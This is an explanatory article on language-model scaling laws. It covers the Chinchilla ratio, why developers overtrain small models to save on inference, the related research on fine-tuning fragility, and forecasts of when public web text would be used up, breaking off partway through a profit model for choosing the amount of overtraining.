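# Training language models beyond the Chinchilla ratio, and when public text runs out

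## The Chinchilla ratio and the forecast that text would run out

A large language model is a program trained to predict what comes next in a text, using a very large collection of writing, most of it from the public web. With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that the best balance is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up. People in the field call this the Chinchilla ratio, after the model the researchers trained to test it. Developers have since gone far past it, to hundreds and even thousands of tokens per parameter, mainly because small models are cheaper to run. People disagree about what this practice means for the supply of human writing, and the dispute starts from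 a forecast of when the largest models would need all the usable text on the public web.

### What a training run costs

In ordinary English, one token is about 0.8 of a word, so a trillion tokens is about 800 billion words. N usually stands for the number of parameters, and D for the number of tokens processed in training. At every token, the model gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss, L, measures how little probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so a lower loss means better prediction.

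Developers count training compute, the arithmetic that a run takes, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The usual estimate comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training also needs a pass backwards through the model, to work out how each parameter should change, and that costs about twice as much again. The total is 6N operations per token, and for a whole run:

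C ≈ 6 × N × D

Inference (running the finished model to answer requests) needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. The compute needed per token therefore depends on the model's size and hardly at all on how much text it was trained on.

### From bigger models to more text

Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, also asked how N and D should grow with the compute budget, and their answer strongly favoured model size. They found that the best N rose as C^0.73 and the best D only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about five and a half times larger and train it on less than twice the text. Developers followed this advice, and for two years the largest models grew while their training sets stayed at around 300 billion tokens.

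| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia, 2021) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The last row comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who traced the earlier result partly to how the training runs were scheduled. Developers normally shrink the adjustments as a run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule for all their models, so the loss they measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been in a run planned for that length. Most of their models were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters.

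Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and looked for the best allocation in three ways. They trained each model size for four different lengths and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, which produced a valley in the loss with the best size at the bottom. Finally they fitted a single formula to all the results:

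L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can foresee exactly what a person will write next. The term A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the finite amount of training text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow.

The ratio follows from a short argument. Suppose a developer makes N one per cent larger and D one per cent smaller, which leaves 6ND as it was. The size penalty falls by about α per cent and the text penalty rises by about β per cent. At the best allocation the two changes cancel:

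α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, both exponents are about one half. With four times the compute, the best model is then twice as large and trained on twice as much text, so the number of tokens per parameter stays about the same. The two direct methods gave exponents between 0.49 and 0.51, and the formula gave 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D.

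That last pair was slightly wrong, which matters to anyone who uses the formula to judge how much text is worth. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original coefficients implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which matched neither the two direct methods nor the Chinchilla model. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed version added to the error. The new fit has α = 0.348 and β = 0.366 and brings the ratio back to about 20.

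With the corrected coefficients, Gopher's size penalty is about 0.05 and its text penalty about 0.13, so most of its avoidable loss came from too little text. For Chinchilla both penalties are 0.08, a smaller total for roughly the same training compute. Chinchilla also did better when the two models were tested, as these figures predict. It scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on a broad test of exam-style questions and beat it on nearly every other evaluation. It is a quarter of Gopher's size and costs much less to run.

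The ratio has limits. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, and they fitted their laws to runs that made less than one full pass over the data, so D in the formula means fresh text. The best ratio also seems to depend on the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and others (2024) in which better data needed fewer tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still uses 20 as its reference point but stresses that this figure minimises loss for a fixed training budget and nothing else.

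Still, the result meant that text needs would rise faster with model size than the earlier advice had implied. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model (one with the best N and D for its budget) would need 21 trillion tokens at a trillion parameters and 216 trillion at ten trillion parameters. Projections this large raise the question of how much text exists.

### How much text, and until when

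In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist argued in a widely read post that a shortage of text would soon hold back larger models. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, the web version of the replication, points out that the post relied on the original coefficients of the loss formula. Later in 2022 Epoch AI (then called Epoch), a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published a first forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026, with median dates in 2024.

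The institute's revised forecast has become the usual baseline. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the median date to 2028 for two reasons. First, the 2022 estimate had counted about 10 trillion tokens of good text, on the assumption that roughly half had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages, which are far more plentiful, could work better than curated collections. Second, other experiments showed that training a model on the same text several times does little harm.

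The new estimate of supply starts from the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. Villalobos and colleagues took 100 words whose frequency in web text they knew, looked up how many results Google reported for each, and used those counts to estimate that the index holds about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated a total of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The number of pages is the least certain figure and could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

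Much of that text is of little use for training. No accepted measure of quality exists, so Villalobos and colleagues relied on filtering experiments. The filters in one experiment removed around 30% of a web dataset, while another got its best results by keeping only about a tenth. They judged that between 10 and 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on. They then adjusted for training on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) had estimated that repeated passes could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size in fresh text. Reaching the upper end would take many passes, each adding less than the one before, so Villalobos and colleagues capped the multiplier at five.

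The result, called the effective stock, is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. In a rough middle case, a fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion, and if repetition makes that worth three times as much, the total is about 300 trillion. The figure therefore includes an allowance for reading a smaller body of text more than once, and does not mean 300 trillion different tokens.

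For demand, Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections. One extends the past. The training sets of about 80 large language models from 2010 to 2024 had grown 2.4 times a year, and the largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. The other starts from a forecast of training compute and applies the Chinchilla ratio. If D = 20N, then C = 6ND becomes C = 6D²/20, and hence:

D = √(20C/6)

The compute-based curve follows the historical one closely until about 2030 and then flattens, because chips, electricity and money limit how fast compute can grow. The final projection weights the two curves equally and crosses the stock of text in 2028 at the median, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. By then the stock has grown slightly, to about 400 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal training run on that many tokens would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP and produce a model with around 20 trillion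 parameters.

The range of forecast dates is narrow, even though the estimated stock of text is uncertain by a factor of ten, because demand grows so quickly. At 2.4 times a year, it rises tenfold in about two years and seven months, so even a large error in the estimated size of the web moves the date only modestly. The date is more sensitive to the growth rate. Epoch AI now estimates, from a list of models that runs to August 2025, that language datasets grow 3.7 times a year. Starting from the same 10 trillion tokens in 2024, datasets growing at that rate would reach 300 trillion over a year sooner. Part of the faster growth may itself come from the disputed practice of training small models beyond the Chinchilla ratio.

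Compute has stayed closer to the baseline. According to Epoch AI's current figures, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The forecast's endpoint is a hundred times larger, and compute would reach it in just under three years at that growth rate. A compute-optimal run with Grok 4's compute would need about 41 trillion tokens, or roughly a seventh of the effective stock.

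### Full use is not the same as shortage

Villalobos and colleagues forecast the year in which the largest training run's dataset would be as big as the effective stock of text, a point often called the data wall. They added that reaching it would not necessarily make text the bottleneck, because developers might turn to text written by models, to images and video, or to methods that learn more from each token. Reports of the forecast tended to omit this distinction. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024) began with the warning that AI systems "could soon run out of what keeps making them smarter". In 2022, Epoch's staff expected high-quality text to be used up within about three years, yet they put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20%.

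A shortage of text is binding when it makes a developer train differently from how it would with more text. One sign would be undertraining, in which a developer builds larger models on the same text, with fewer tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, because it can't get more good text. Developers could use all public text without facing a binding shortage if other data can fill the gap. They could also face one before then, since they may lack the legal right to some of the text, or may run out of one valuable kind while plenty of ordinary web pages remain.

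The amount of text in a training run is also a poor guide to the amount available. Gopher's developers trained it on 300 billion tokens. A few months later, they trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens from the same collection, and had to repeat text from only two of its six parts, the filtered web pages and Wikipedia. They hadn't used the extra text for Gopher because the best advice at the time was to use their compute on a larger model.

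The 2028 date depends on the assumption that the largest models stay near 20 tokens per parameter. Training at a higher ratio, known as overtraining, raises two questions that people often conflate. The first is whether overtraining brought forward the point at which a training run would use the whole effective stock. The second is whether the spread of overtraining shows that text was not in short supply, since a developer that uses text freely to save on computing does not behave like one that is short of text.

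## Why developers train smaller models on more text

The Chinchilla ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute used to answer users' requests after training. A popular model can process trillions of tokens for its users, and a smaller model uses less compute on each one. Developers can make up for the smaller size, up to a point, by training on more text. The case for overtraining depends mostly on how much extra compute that training takes.

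### Compute over a model's lifetime

Inference takes about 2N operations per token, for the tokens in a user's request as well as those in the answer. If S is the number of tokens a model processes for its users before its developer retires it, then:

lifetime compute ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × N × S

The first term is training and the second is inference. Removing a parameter saves two operations on each of the S tokens. It also raises the loss, so the developer has to increase D to bring the loss back down.

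Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The fit by Besiroglu and colleagues (A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658) puts its size penalty at 0.0815 and its text penalty at 0.0752. Halving the number of parameters multiplies the size penalty by 2^0.3478, or 1.27, raising it to 0.1037. To keep the same loss, the text penalty has to fall to 0.0530, a cut of about 30%. The text penalty is proportional to 1/D^0.3658, where D is the number of training tokens, so this cut requires 2.6 times as much text.

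The smaller model therefore needs about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. It has half the parameters but trains on 2.6 times the text, so training takes 30% more compute. It then uses 70 billion fewer operations for each token it serves, so the savings equal the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens.

Halving the model a second time is a much worse bargain:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Served tokens needed to beat the 70-billion model |
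|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | – |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 2.5 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | about 1,700 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 24 trillion |

The size penalty now makes up most of the avoidable loss, so the text penalty has to become very small to match Chinchilla's loss. Below about 11 billion parameters, the size penalty alone would exceed Chinchilla's two penalties combined, so according to the formula, no amount of text could bring the loss down to Chinchilla's.

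The break-even point shows when a smaller model beats a larger one, but a developer wants the cheapest model of all. The one-per-cent argument that gave the Chinchilla ratio works here too. Make N one per cent smaller and add enough text to restore the loss. The inference bill falls by one per cent, while the training bill changes by an amount that depends on how much text the developer had to add. At the cheapest model these changes cancel, which gives:

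α × A/N^α = (1 + S/3D) × β × B/D^β

When S is zero, this is the condition for the least training compute. If the model serves far fewer tokens than it was trained on, the bracket stays close to 1 and the Chinchilla ratio is nearly right. When S reaches 3D, the bracket is 2 and the best model is clearly smaller. The 35-billion-parameter model in the example is the choice that uses the least lifetime compute at about 9.4 trillion served tokens, 25% less than the 70-billion-parameter model.

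### How much use it takes

When Meta released its first LLaMA models in 2023, its researchers said they had kept the models small to lower running costs. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) at Databricks formalized this reasoning. They looked for the lowest lifetime compute needed to reach a fixed loss, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had looked for the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. The equations have no simple general solution, so the Databricks team solved them numerically for a range of losses and levels of demand.

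"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" concludes that a developer who expects about a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla ratio suggests. The average request in the paper's conversation data had 70 tokens of input and 215 of output, so a billion requests come to about 285 billion tokens. If a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens, training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead saves 17% of the total compute for training and serving. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion served tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%.

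These figures use the original Chinchilla coefficients, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. The correction strengthens the argument, because the best choice in the 30-billion case now has about 12 billion parameters and saves about 43%. Under the original coefficients, the larger model was already trained on well over 20 tokens per parameter, so there was less to gain from adding more.

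The threshold of a billion requests is a rough guide, because the effect of demand depends on how many tokens the model serves relative to the size of its training set. For a 70-billion-parameter model, serving 2 trillion tokens, or about 7 billion requests, hardly changes the best allocation of compute. Sardana and colleagues found that a Chinchilla-style model of that size would use only 1.3% more compute than the best alternative.

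The same model would cost 36% more in money. During training, chips process large blocks of text at once and run at perhaps half of their arithmetic capacity. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, so the chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips run at 1% of capacity while generating output, which makes each operation cost about fifty times as much as in training.

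This assumption has a large effect on the worked example. About three quarters of the tokens in an average request are output. If chips run at 50% of capacity in training and on input, and at 1% on output, the 35-billion-parameter model makes up for its extra training after serving about 67 billion tokens (some 235 million requests) instead of 2.5 trillion. If output runs at 10% of capacity, it takes about 630 billion tokens. Developers can also serve models on cheaper chips and with less precise numbers, which would raise both token counts. But 1% is the low end of what people had measured, so the break-even point varies a great deal between developers.

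The developer has to predict demand before training starts to make this calculation. It also assumes equal demand for two models of equal quality, although Sardana and colleagues note that the smaller one may attract more use because it answers faster. Some developers choose a small model for the simpler reason that a larger one won't fit into the memory of the machines they want to run it on.

The formula includes no price for text. Sardana and colleagues describe their setting as "data rich" and short of compute, and assume that a developer can always get enough text for the longer training run. Their result explains why a developer with plenty of text would overtrain, but it does not show what a developer running out of text should do.

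### Whether the loss keeps falling

The worked example depends on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted almost entirely to runs with fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter. Developers have since gone far beyond that range. Meta, for example, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. In 2023 the researcher Harm de Vries suggested that a model smaller than about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never match a model of the optimal size, however much text it was trained on.

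Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, in six sizes from 150 million to 6 billion parameters, to find out what happens at high ratios of training tokens to parameters. They used between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter and repeated no text. At every size, the loss kept falling as the ratio rose, and scores on a large collection of question-answering and reasoning tests improved too. Each extra unit of compute lowered the loss at a similar rate at all ratios from 20 to 500.

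However, only the 150-million-parameter model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, so the most extreme results come from a tiny model. Sardana and colleagues saw no plateau and concluded that their results didn't support de Vries's critical size, but this doesn't rule the idea out. The Chinchilla formula also predicts that loss never stops falling with more training, though for any given model size it approaches a limit that a larger model can beat.

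Their second finding weakens the case for very high ratios. They fitted the Chinchilla formula first only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, then to sets that included longer and longer runs. The fitted curve became flatter each time, so the fit to only the runs up to that limit overestimated how much additional text would help. Even the fit to all the runs did badly on the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model.

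Part of the trouble is that the formula adds a size penalty to a separate text penalty, so it predicts that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two collections of 404 and 134 training runs. They found that increasing size and text together lowers the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. A small model therefore benefits less from extra text than the formula predicts, which fits the earlier result.

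Their solution is to raise the sum of the two penalties to a power, k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Letting k vary cut the average error in predicting longer runs from 1.98% to 0.88% on one collection and from 1.44% to 0.58% on the other. Videau and colleagues report that the two formulas give ratios that differ about a hundredfold when extended to the compute of the largest current runs. The figure of 20 is therefore less certain at that scale than its wide use suggests.

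In the worked example, replacing a model with one half its size therefore probably takes somewhat more than 2.6 times the text. The 29 trillion tokens in the last row of the table are likely a serious underestimate. Moderate overtraining is still worthwhile in these calculations, but it needs more text for the same quality than the original formula predicts.

### Many answers to one question

So far the calculation has assumed that a model answers each request once. Developers can also spend extra compute on a hard question by having the model write many answers, in the hope that at least one is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

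1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts. A smaller model is right less often, but the developer can run more attempts with it on the same budget.

In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) accounted for this trade-off when choosing model size and the amount of training text. They set one compute budget for training, 6ND, and another for inference, 2Nk, which is the compute needed to produce one token in each of k answers. With a fixed inference budget, halving the model size N doubles the number of answers k. They then looked for the combination of model size and text that gave the best results when the model used all the attempts the inference budget allowed, and called the resulting relationships Train-to-Test scaling laws. Under these laws, overtraining can be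 worthwhile even if few people use the model, because the compute saved by running a smaller model goes into extra attempts at the same question.

Roberts and colleagues made the forecast in two ways. One adds a term, G/k^γ, to the Chinchilla formula, so that the penalty for too few attempts shrinks as the number of attempts, k, grows, just as the other penalties shrink with model size and amount of text. The other predicts accuracy directly, which requires more than the average success rate. Suppose a model always fails on half the questions and succeeds 20% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, which would suggest a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The actual chance is 45%, because extra attempts don't help on the questions it always fails. They therefore modelled how difficulty varies across questions.

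They fitted both versions to 106 small models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters, on eight tasks. Four were public tests of science questions and word prediction, and four were sets of simple questions that they generated with other AI models. Under both versions, the best choice was a model much smaller than the Chinchilla ratio would give, trained on far more text.

To check the forecast, the researchers refitted the formulas to the 85 models that others had already trained and used them to predict the results of 21 overtrained models of their own. The average error was 2.8% for the first version and 8.4% for the second, and both were slightly too optimistic. At the same training and inference budgets, the best overtrained model beat the best conventional one on all eight tasks. On a set of simple reasoning questions, a model with 37 million parameters scored 57.9%, against 18.4%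 for one with 901 million.

The budgets explain much of this gap. The 37-million-parameter model could make 27 attempts at each question, while the 901-million-parameter model could make only one. With the training compute available, the larger model would also have been trained on only about 5 tokens per parameter, well below the usual ratio of 20, while the smaller one would have been trained on about 3,100.

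After a model's main training, called pretraining, developers normally fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the task they want it to do. Roberts and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning removed the advantage on the three tasks that had suitable training examples. The table gives the share of questions with at least one correct answer. The last two columns are for fine-tuning that corrected the model only on the answers, not on the wording of the questions.

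| Task | Overtrained, before | Conventional, before | Overtrained, after | Conventional, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 1.40% | 0.30% | 2.60% | 0.38% |
| SciQ | 1.20% | 0.22% | 66.80% | 57.60% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14% | 0.07% | 8.20% | 3.40% |

The overtrained models stayed ahead, including under another form of fine-tuning. But the best ratio was somewhat lower after fine-tuning than before. On SciQ, the only one of the three tasks with high scores, the relative gap shrank considerably.

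It is hard to know how well these results apply to large models, because all the models tested had fewer than a billion parameters and several of the scores are close to zero. The measure also counts a question as solved if any of the answers is right. That suits problems whose answers are easy to check, such as code with tests or proofs that a computer can verify. For an essay or advice, 27 attempts help only if there is a good way to choose among them.

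### Whether overtrained models are harder to adapt

The slightly lower ratio after fine-tuning is consistent with an earlier finding. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that extra pretraining can make a model better before fine-tuning but worse after it. They called this "catastrophic overtraining".

Springer and colleagues' main evidence comes from OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters whose developers published copies saved at different stages of training. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these copies to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies trained on more text always did better. Afterwards, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several general tests. It did about as well as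 a copy trained on half as much text. The decline began after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter.

A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens showed no such decline. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, so it is unclear whether larger models are immune or this one hadn't reached the ratio at which the decline begins. Where the decline did appear, the ratio was far above the 104 in the worked example.

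Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of the adjustments to the parameters, as a run proceeds, so the saved copies differed in how far it had fallen as well as in how much text they had been trained on. To separate the two effects, Springer and colleagues trained their own models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run.

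They then added random noise to the trained models' parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had seen more text, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Up to a certain point, the benefit of more text outweighed this growing fragility, but beyond it, more text made the adjusted model worse. Gentler fine-tuning reduced the damage, though the model sometimes learned the new task less well.

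A simple mathematical model helps to explain the pattern. Springer and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest regularities in its data first and weaker ones later. Each regularity it learns lowers the loss, but also gives noise one more place to do harm. In their result, the nth regularity is no longer worth learning once

2dγ² > σₙ

where σₙ is its strength, d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. Since each new regularity is weaker than the last, long enough training eventually reaches this point if the noise is large enough. Real language models are far more complicated, so this shows how the effect could arise and doesn't predict when it will.

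Several later papers attribute much of the problem to how developers lower the learning rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied sharpness, meaning how much a model changes when its parameters move slightly, in two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The models' developers had held the learning rate steady for most of the run and lowered it only near the end. Sharpness stayed flat while the rate was steady, then rose steeply as the rate fell. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the loss of general ability after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues concluded that the falling learning rate drives the problem, "rather than token budget alone", though they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

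The amount of text probably still matters. Springer's team lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of training in all of its small models, and those trained for longer were more fragile. Plausibly, a long run and a falling learning rate together cause the fragility. If so, developers can reduce it without giving up long runs.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tried keeping the learning rate constant to the end of pretraining. This gave a higher pretraining loss but better models after fine-tuning. With 8 billion parameters, the average test score was 1.1 points higher than that of the best model trained with a falling rate. With 1 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the Chinchilla amount, it was 0.7 points higher. They compared training methods at the same amount of text, so their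 results show how to make a heavily overtrained model easier to adapt, but not whether it adapts as well as one trained on less text.

Three of the researchers behind the original warning also worked on a remedy, described in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026). The training method favours parameter values that keep the loss low even when they change slightly. In a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens, it reduced the damage from fine-tuning on computer code by 80%. The advantage grew with the amount of training text, while models trained in the standard way became steadily easier to damage.

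The method roughly doubles the cost of training, but developers can use it for just the final stage. Watts and colleagues used it for the last 50 billion tokens of training a billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 4 trillion. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model lost 31% less of its general ability than one finished in the standard way. The loss was 40% smaller when they compressed the model by storing each parameter in four bits. The compression result matters for the cost argument because developers who overtrain a model to make it cheap to run often compress it as well.

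Changes to fine-tuning also help. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving gradually from the pretraining task to the new one, instead of switching all at once, reduced the damage from overtraining. Mixing some of the pretraining text into the fine-tuning data also reduced it.

Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Springer's team didn't test reinforcement learning, and the evidence so far suggests the opposite of their result. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models pretrained on more text improved faster under reinforcement learning. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the logarithm of the number of tokens was 0.84, and model size had a weaker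 effect. A developer that expects to do a lot of reinforcement learning therefore has a reason to use more text besides the savings on inference.

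## The view that overtraining brings the data wall closer

Cheaper serving, repeated attempts and reinforcement learning all give developers reasons to train on more text than the Chinchilla ratio suggests. If they do so in their largest training runs, they will use up the stock of public text sooner than a forecast based on 20 tokens per parameter predicts. Villalobos and colleagues made this argument in the 2024 paper that contains the forecast, warning that text could become a significant bottleneck this decade, "particularly if LLMs continue to be intensively overtrained".

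### The square-root rule

The forecast's formula for the amount of training text assumes 20 tokens per parameter. With any other ratio, r, it becomes:

D = √(rC/6)

A developer who overtrains by a factor of k uses 20 × k tokens per parameter. With the same compute, the amount of text grows by a factor of √k and the model shrinks by the same factor. Fivefold overtraining therefore needs 2.2 times as much text, and 100-fold overtraining needs ten times as much.

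The table applies the rule to a run with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The figures are illustrative and don't describe how xAI trained that model.

| Overtraining factor | Tokens per parameter | Training tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 41 trillion | 2 trillion |
| 5 | 100 | 91 trillion | 910 billion |
| 10 | 200 | 129 trillion | 650 billion |
| 100 | 2,000 | 408 trillion | 200 billion |

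The run in the last row would use the entire effective stock, and at least one developer already had enough compute for it in 2025.

To turn this into years, suppose that training datasets grow g-fold a year. Overtraining raises the demand for text by √k at once, and demand would otherwise have taken t years to grow that much, where g^t = √k. The date of full use therefore comes earlier by:

t = ln(√k) / ln(g)

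If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, as Villalobos and colleagues measured, fivefold overtraining brings the data wall 0.9 years closer. The shift is larger when datasets grow more slowly, because the same increase in demand then equals more years of growth.

| Annual growth of datasets | 5-fold overtraining | 10-fold | 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.0 years | 2.8 years | 5.7 years |
| 1.9 times | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
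| 2.4 times | 0.9 years | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 3.7 times | 0.6 years | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |

The second row is the low end of Villalobos and colleagues' uncertainty range for past growth, and the last is Epoch AI's more recent estimate. The first row could apply if limits on chips and electricity slow the growth of compute.

The formula treats the stock of text as fixed, but in the forecast it grows from about 300 trillion tokens to 400 trillion by 2028, or about 7% a year. This growth makes each shift slightly larger, because demand catches up with supply a little more slowly. Fivefold overtraining makes the text run out almost exactly one year earlier, and 100-fold overtraining about 2.9 years earlier.

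A one-year difference is significant because some large new sources of text would delay the bottleneck by only slightly longer. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that private social media posts and instant messages could raise the total raw stock to about 3 quadrillion tokens. Even if developers could use all of it, which the researchers consider unlikely for legal and practical reasons, the delay would be only about a year and a half, and overtraining by a factor of 14 would cancel it.

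However, a constant overtraining factor brings the date forward only once. After the switch, datasets are larger but grow at the same rate as before. They grow faster only if developers keep raising the ratio of tokens to parameters. If compute grew fivefold a year and the ratio stayed fixed, datasets would grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year. For datasets to grow 3.7-fold a year with the same growth in compute, the ratio would have to rise about 2.7-fold every year.

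Adding the full shift to the headline forecast may count some overtraining twice, because half of that forecast extrapolates from the past growth of real datasets. Those include the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3, whose smaller versions Meta had already overtrained heavily.

### Keeping the quality the same

The square-root rule assumes that the developer keeps training compute fixed and accepts a slightly worse model. According to the formula fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, fivefold overtraining raises the avoidable loss (the size and text penalties together) by about 4%. The model is then as good as a compute-optimal one trained with 20% less compute. At 100-fold, the avoidable loss is 35% higher, equivalent to wasting over 80% of the compute.

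A developer may instead want a smaller model that is as good as the larger one it replaces, as in the earlier example of halving Chinchilla's size. The next table compares the two cases, with datasets growing by a factor of 2.4 each year.

| Overtraining factor | Text needed, same compute | Text needed, same quality | Training compute needed, same quality | Years sooner, same compute | Years sooner, same quality |
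|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 4.0 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 times | 24 times | 5.6 times | 2.6 | 3.6 |

The difference is small for moderate overtraining but grows large at extreme ratios. The true difference is probably even larger, because Sardana and colleagues found that the usual fit overestimates the benefit of extra text at extreme ratios.

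For the largest runs, the same-compute columns are the better guide, because a developer already using all the compute it can get can't use 5.6 times as much to preserve quality. The same-quality columns apply to models below that limit, where a developer can use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for serving.

These smaller models could run out of text first. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that training a small model on an enormous amount of text takes comparatively little compute. For example, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 300 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than 3% of Grok 4's training compute. Several companies could do a training run of that size, so compute no longer prevents a run from using the whole effective stock.

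According to the fitted formula, though, training on 300 trillion tokens would lower such a model's avoidable loss by only about 10% compared with the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3, and even this estimate is probably too optimistic. The extra training would be worthwhile only if demand for a small model were very heavy.

### How much overtraining would pay

The size of the shift depends on how much overtraining developers choose. Villalobos and colleagues tried to derive this from the economics of selling a model's output, in an appendix to the 2024 paper. Their imagined developer chooses the model's size, the amount of training text and the price per token to maximise:

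profit = S × (P − 2N) − 6ND

S is the number of tokens the developer sells and P is the price of each, in units in which one operation costs 1. P − 2N is therefore the margin on each token. A single compute budget, C₀, has to cover both training and serving:

6ND + 2NS = C₀

Demand depends on the model's quality and its price:

S = S₀ × R^(−q) × P^(−h)

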